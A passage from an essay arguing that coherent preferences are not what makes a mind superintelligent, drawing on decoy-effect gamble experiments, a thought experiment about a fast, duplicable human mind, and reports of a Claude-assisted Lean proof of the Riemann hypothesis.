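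A person who can't multiply these numbers exactly can still see which chance is highest and which prize is largest. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* considers the extreme case, in which a person knows only these rankings. Suppose that, in her experience, chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and prizes evenly from $0 to $20, and that neither depends on the other. When only A and B are available, each is better in one respect and worse in the other. The larger of two such numbers lies on average two-thirds of the way up its range, and the smaller lies one-third of the way up. She therefore expects both gambles to be worth the same:

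2/3 × 1/3 × $20 = $4.44.

With three gambles, the highest, middle and lowest numbers lie on average three-quarters, one-half and one-quarter of the way up. When A's decoy is present, A has the highest chance and the middle prize, while B has the lowest chance and the highest prize. Her estimates are now

A: 3/4 × 1/2 × $20 = $7.50,

B: 1/4 × 3/4 × $20 = $3.75.

With B's decoy, B has the middle chance and the highest prize, while A has the highest chance and the lowest prize. This reverses the order of the two estimates, so she should pick A with one decoy and B with the other, although neither gamble has changed.

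Howes and colleagues gave their model both the rankings and a rough calculation of each gamble's value. The model never reversed its preference when the calculation was exact, and it did so more often as the calculation became less accurate. The reversals were part of a good strategy, since a model that used both the rankings and the rough calculation earned more on average than one that used the calculation alone.

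This reverses premise 4, because greater capability comes first and makes the agent more coherent. Forcing the model to choose consistently without improving its arithmetic could reduce its earnings. A shopkeeper can exploit the strategy by adding a decoy that makes an expensive product look good. But choosing the wrong one of Wedell's two gambles costs only 9 cents on average.

Some evidence fits this account. Howes and colleagues report that the effect is weaker when people have more glucose in their blood and when the gambles differ more in value. It also tends to be weaker when people have to hurry. This is consistent with the model, in which reversals become rarer when people also misjudge the rankings, but it would be surprising if less thought always made people less coherent.

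### A coherent person and a fast mind

Suppose a scientist's preferences became perfectly coherent and nothing else about her changed. This assumption favors premise 4, since perfect coherence would normally take more computation than she has. If she then studied for eight hours every day for 50 years, she would study for 146,000 hours. If it takes 10,000 hours to reach the top of a field, she could do so in 14 fields.

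She might be the most accomplished person who ever lived, but she would not be superintelligent, because 14 fields fall far short of nearly every domain. In each field she would be competing with equally talented people who had spent their whole careers on it. She would still think about one thing at a time and hold about seven items in mind, and she could not copy what she had learned.

Suppose someone makes a software copy of the same scientist as she was before the change, with all her tempers, cravings and broken resolutions. The copy runs a thousand times faster than a brain, and anyone can duplicate it. In one day it does 2.7 years of thinking. If it spent a third of its time studying, it could put 10,000 hours into each of 292 fields within a year. It might have room for all that knowledge, since Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who took in 10 bits per second nonstop for 100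 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and that the brain's connections can store at most about 50 terabytes.

The copy would also make mistakes a thousand times faster. If it had the saver's habit, it would spend £364,000 a year on bank fees. But even if overrides wasted nine-tenths of its effort, it would still do a hundred times as much useful thinking as a person who wasted no effort.

Duplicates could help one another too. If a person has a 37% chance of sticking to a plan despite their impulses, and ten duplicates try it separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. This assumes their failures are independent, which is doubtful because they have the same temper and might react to the same bad news in the same way.

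The fast mind could do a century of work on a problem in about five weeks, so it would probably count as superintelligent, at least in fields where progress depends mainly on thinking. Speed would not always help, since cell cultures would grow no faster and some problems might need ideas that this scientist would never have. It is also unclear whether a thousand duplicates would be one intellect or a crowd, although they would be more like one if they could swap memories.

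If this judgement is right, perfect coherence would not make a person superintelligent, and a mind with ordinary human inconsistencies could become superintelligent by other means. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the fast mind's inconsistencies would stay ordinary. Nobody knows how consistent a person's aims would stay over a thousand years of experience, and AI models' errors become less consistent as they reason for longer.

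### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems already have some of the fast mind's advantages, since their owners can copy them and train them on far more text than anyone could read. Some of their results in mathematics go beyond what people had achieved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed.

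Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes their joint statement, which expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude developed the arguments, and by the end Claude had far surpassed him.

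Claude did not need coherent preferences about anything else to do this. A model with circular preferences among pets or sums of money could still have found the same argument. Alpöge chose the aim, and Lean rejected any step that didn't follow, so Claude could be wrong many times as long as it was eventually right. The proof has about 17 million lines, so one uncorrected error per million lines would have left about 17 errors, any of which could have invalidated it. Much of the necessary consistency therefore came from outside the model, as it does for a founder whose board and budget restrain him.

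Still, the work had to stay coherent for six weeks. Lean checks whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful for the proof, so Lean would not have helped if Claude had kept abandoning promising arguments for no reason. The proof is evidence that an AI can achieve a superhuman result with help from a person and a checking program if its work on that one project is coherent enough. This fits the moderate version of premise 3 and counts against a version that requires one utility function for everything an agent does.

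It is harder to tell what had held people back. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a related result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that this proof combined ideas people had toyed with, perhaps without "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together. Lack of courage could be an override if mathematicians thought the approach was worth trying but avoided it for fear of wasting years. Foresight and mental capacity are part of raw capability.

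Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival proof of the full hypothesis, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, ordinary human inconsistency did not prevent a person from solving even this problem. AI's advantage would then be more one of speed and scale, since mathematicians have used it to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

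This does not make Claude superintelligent, because mathematics is only one domain. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner has to balance the wishes of two families, keep to decisions made months earlier and know when new information justifies changing them. No program can certify that each step is right. If AI models still fail at such tasks after mastering mathematics, incoherence may limit performance on these tasks more than it does in mathematics.
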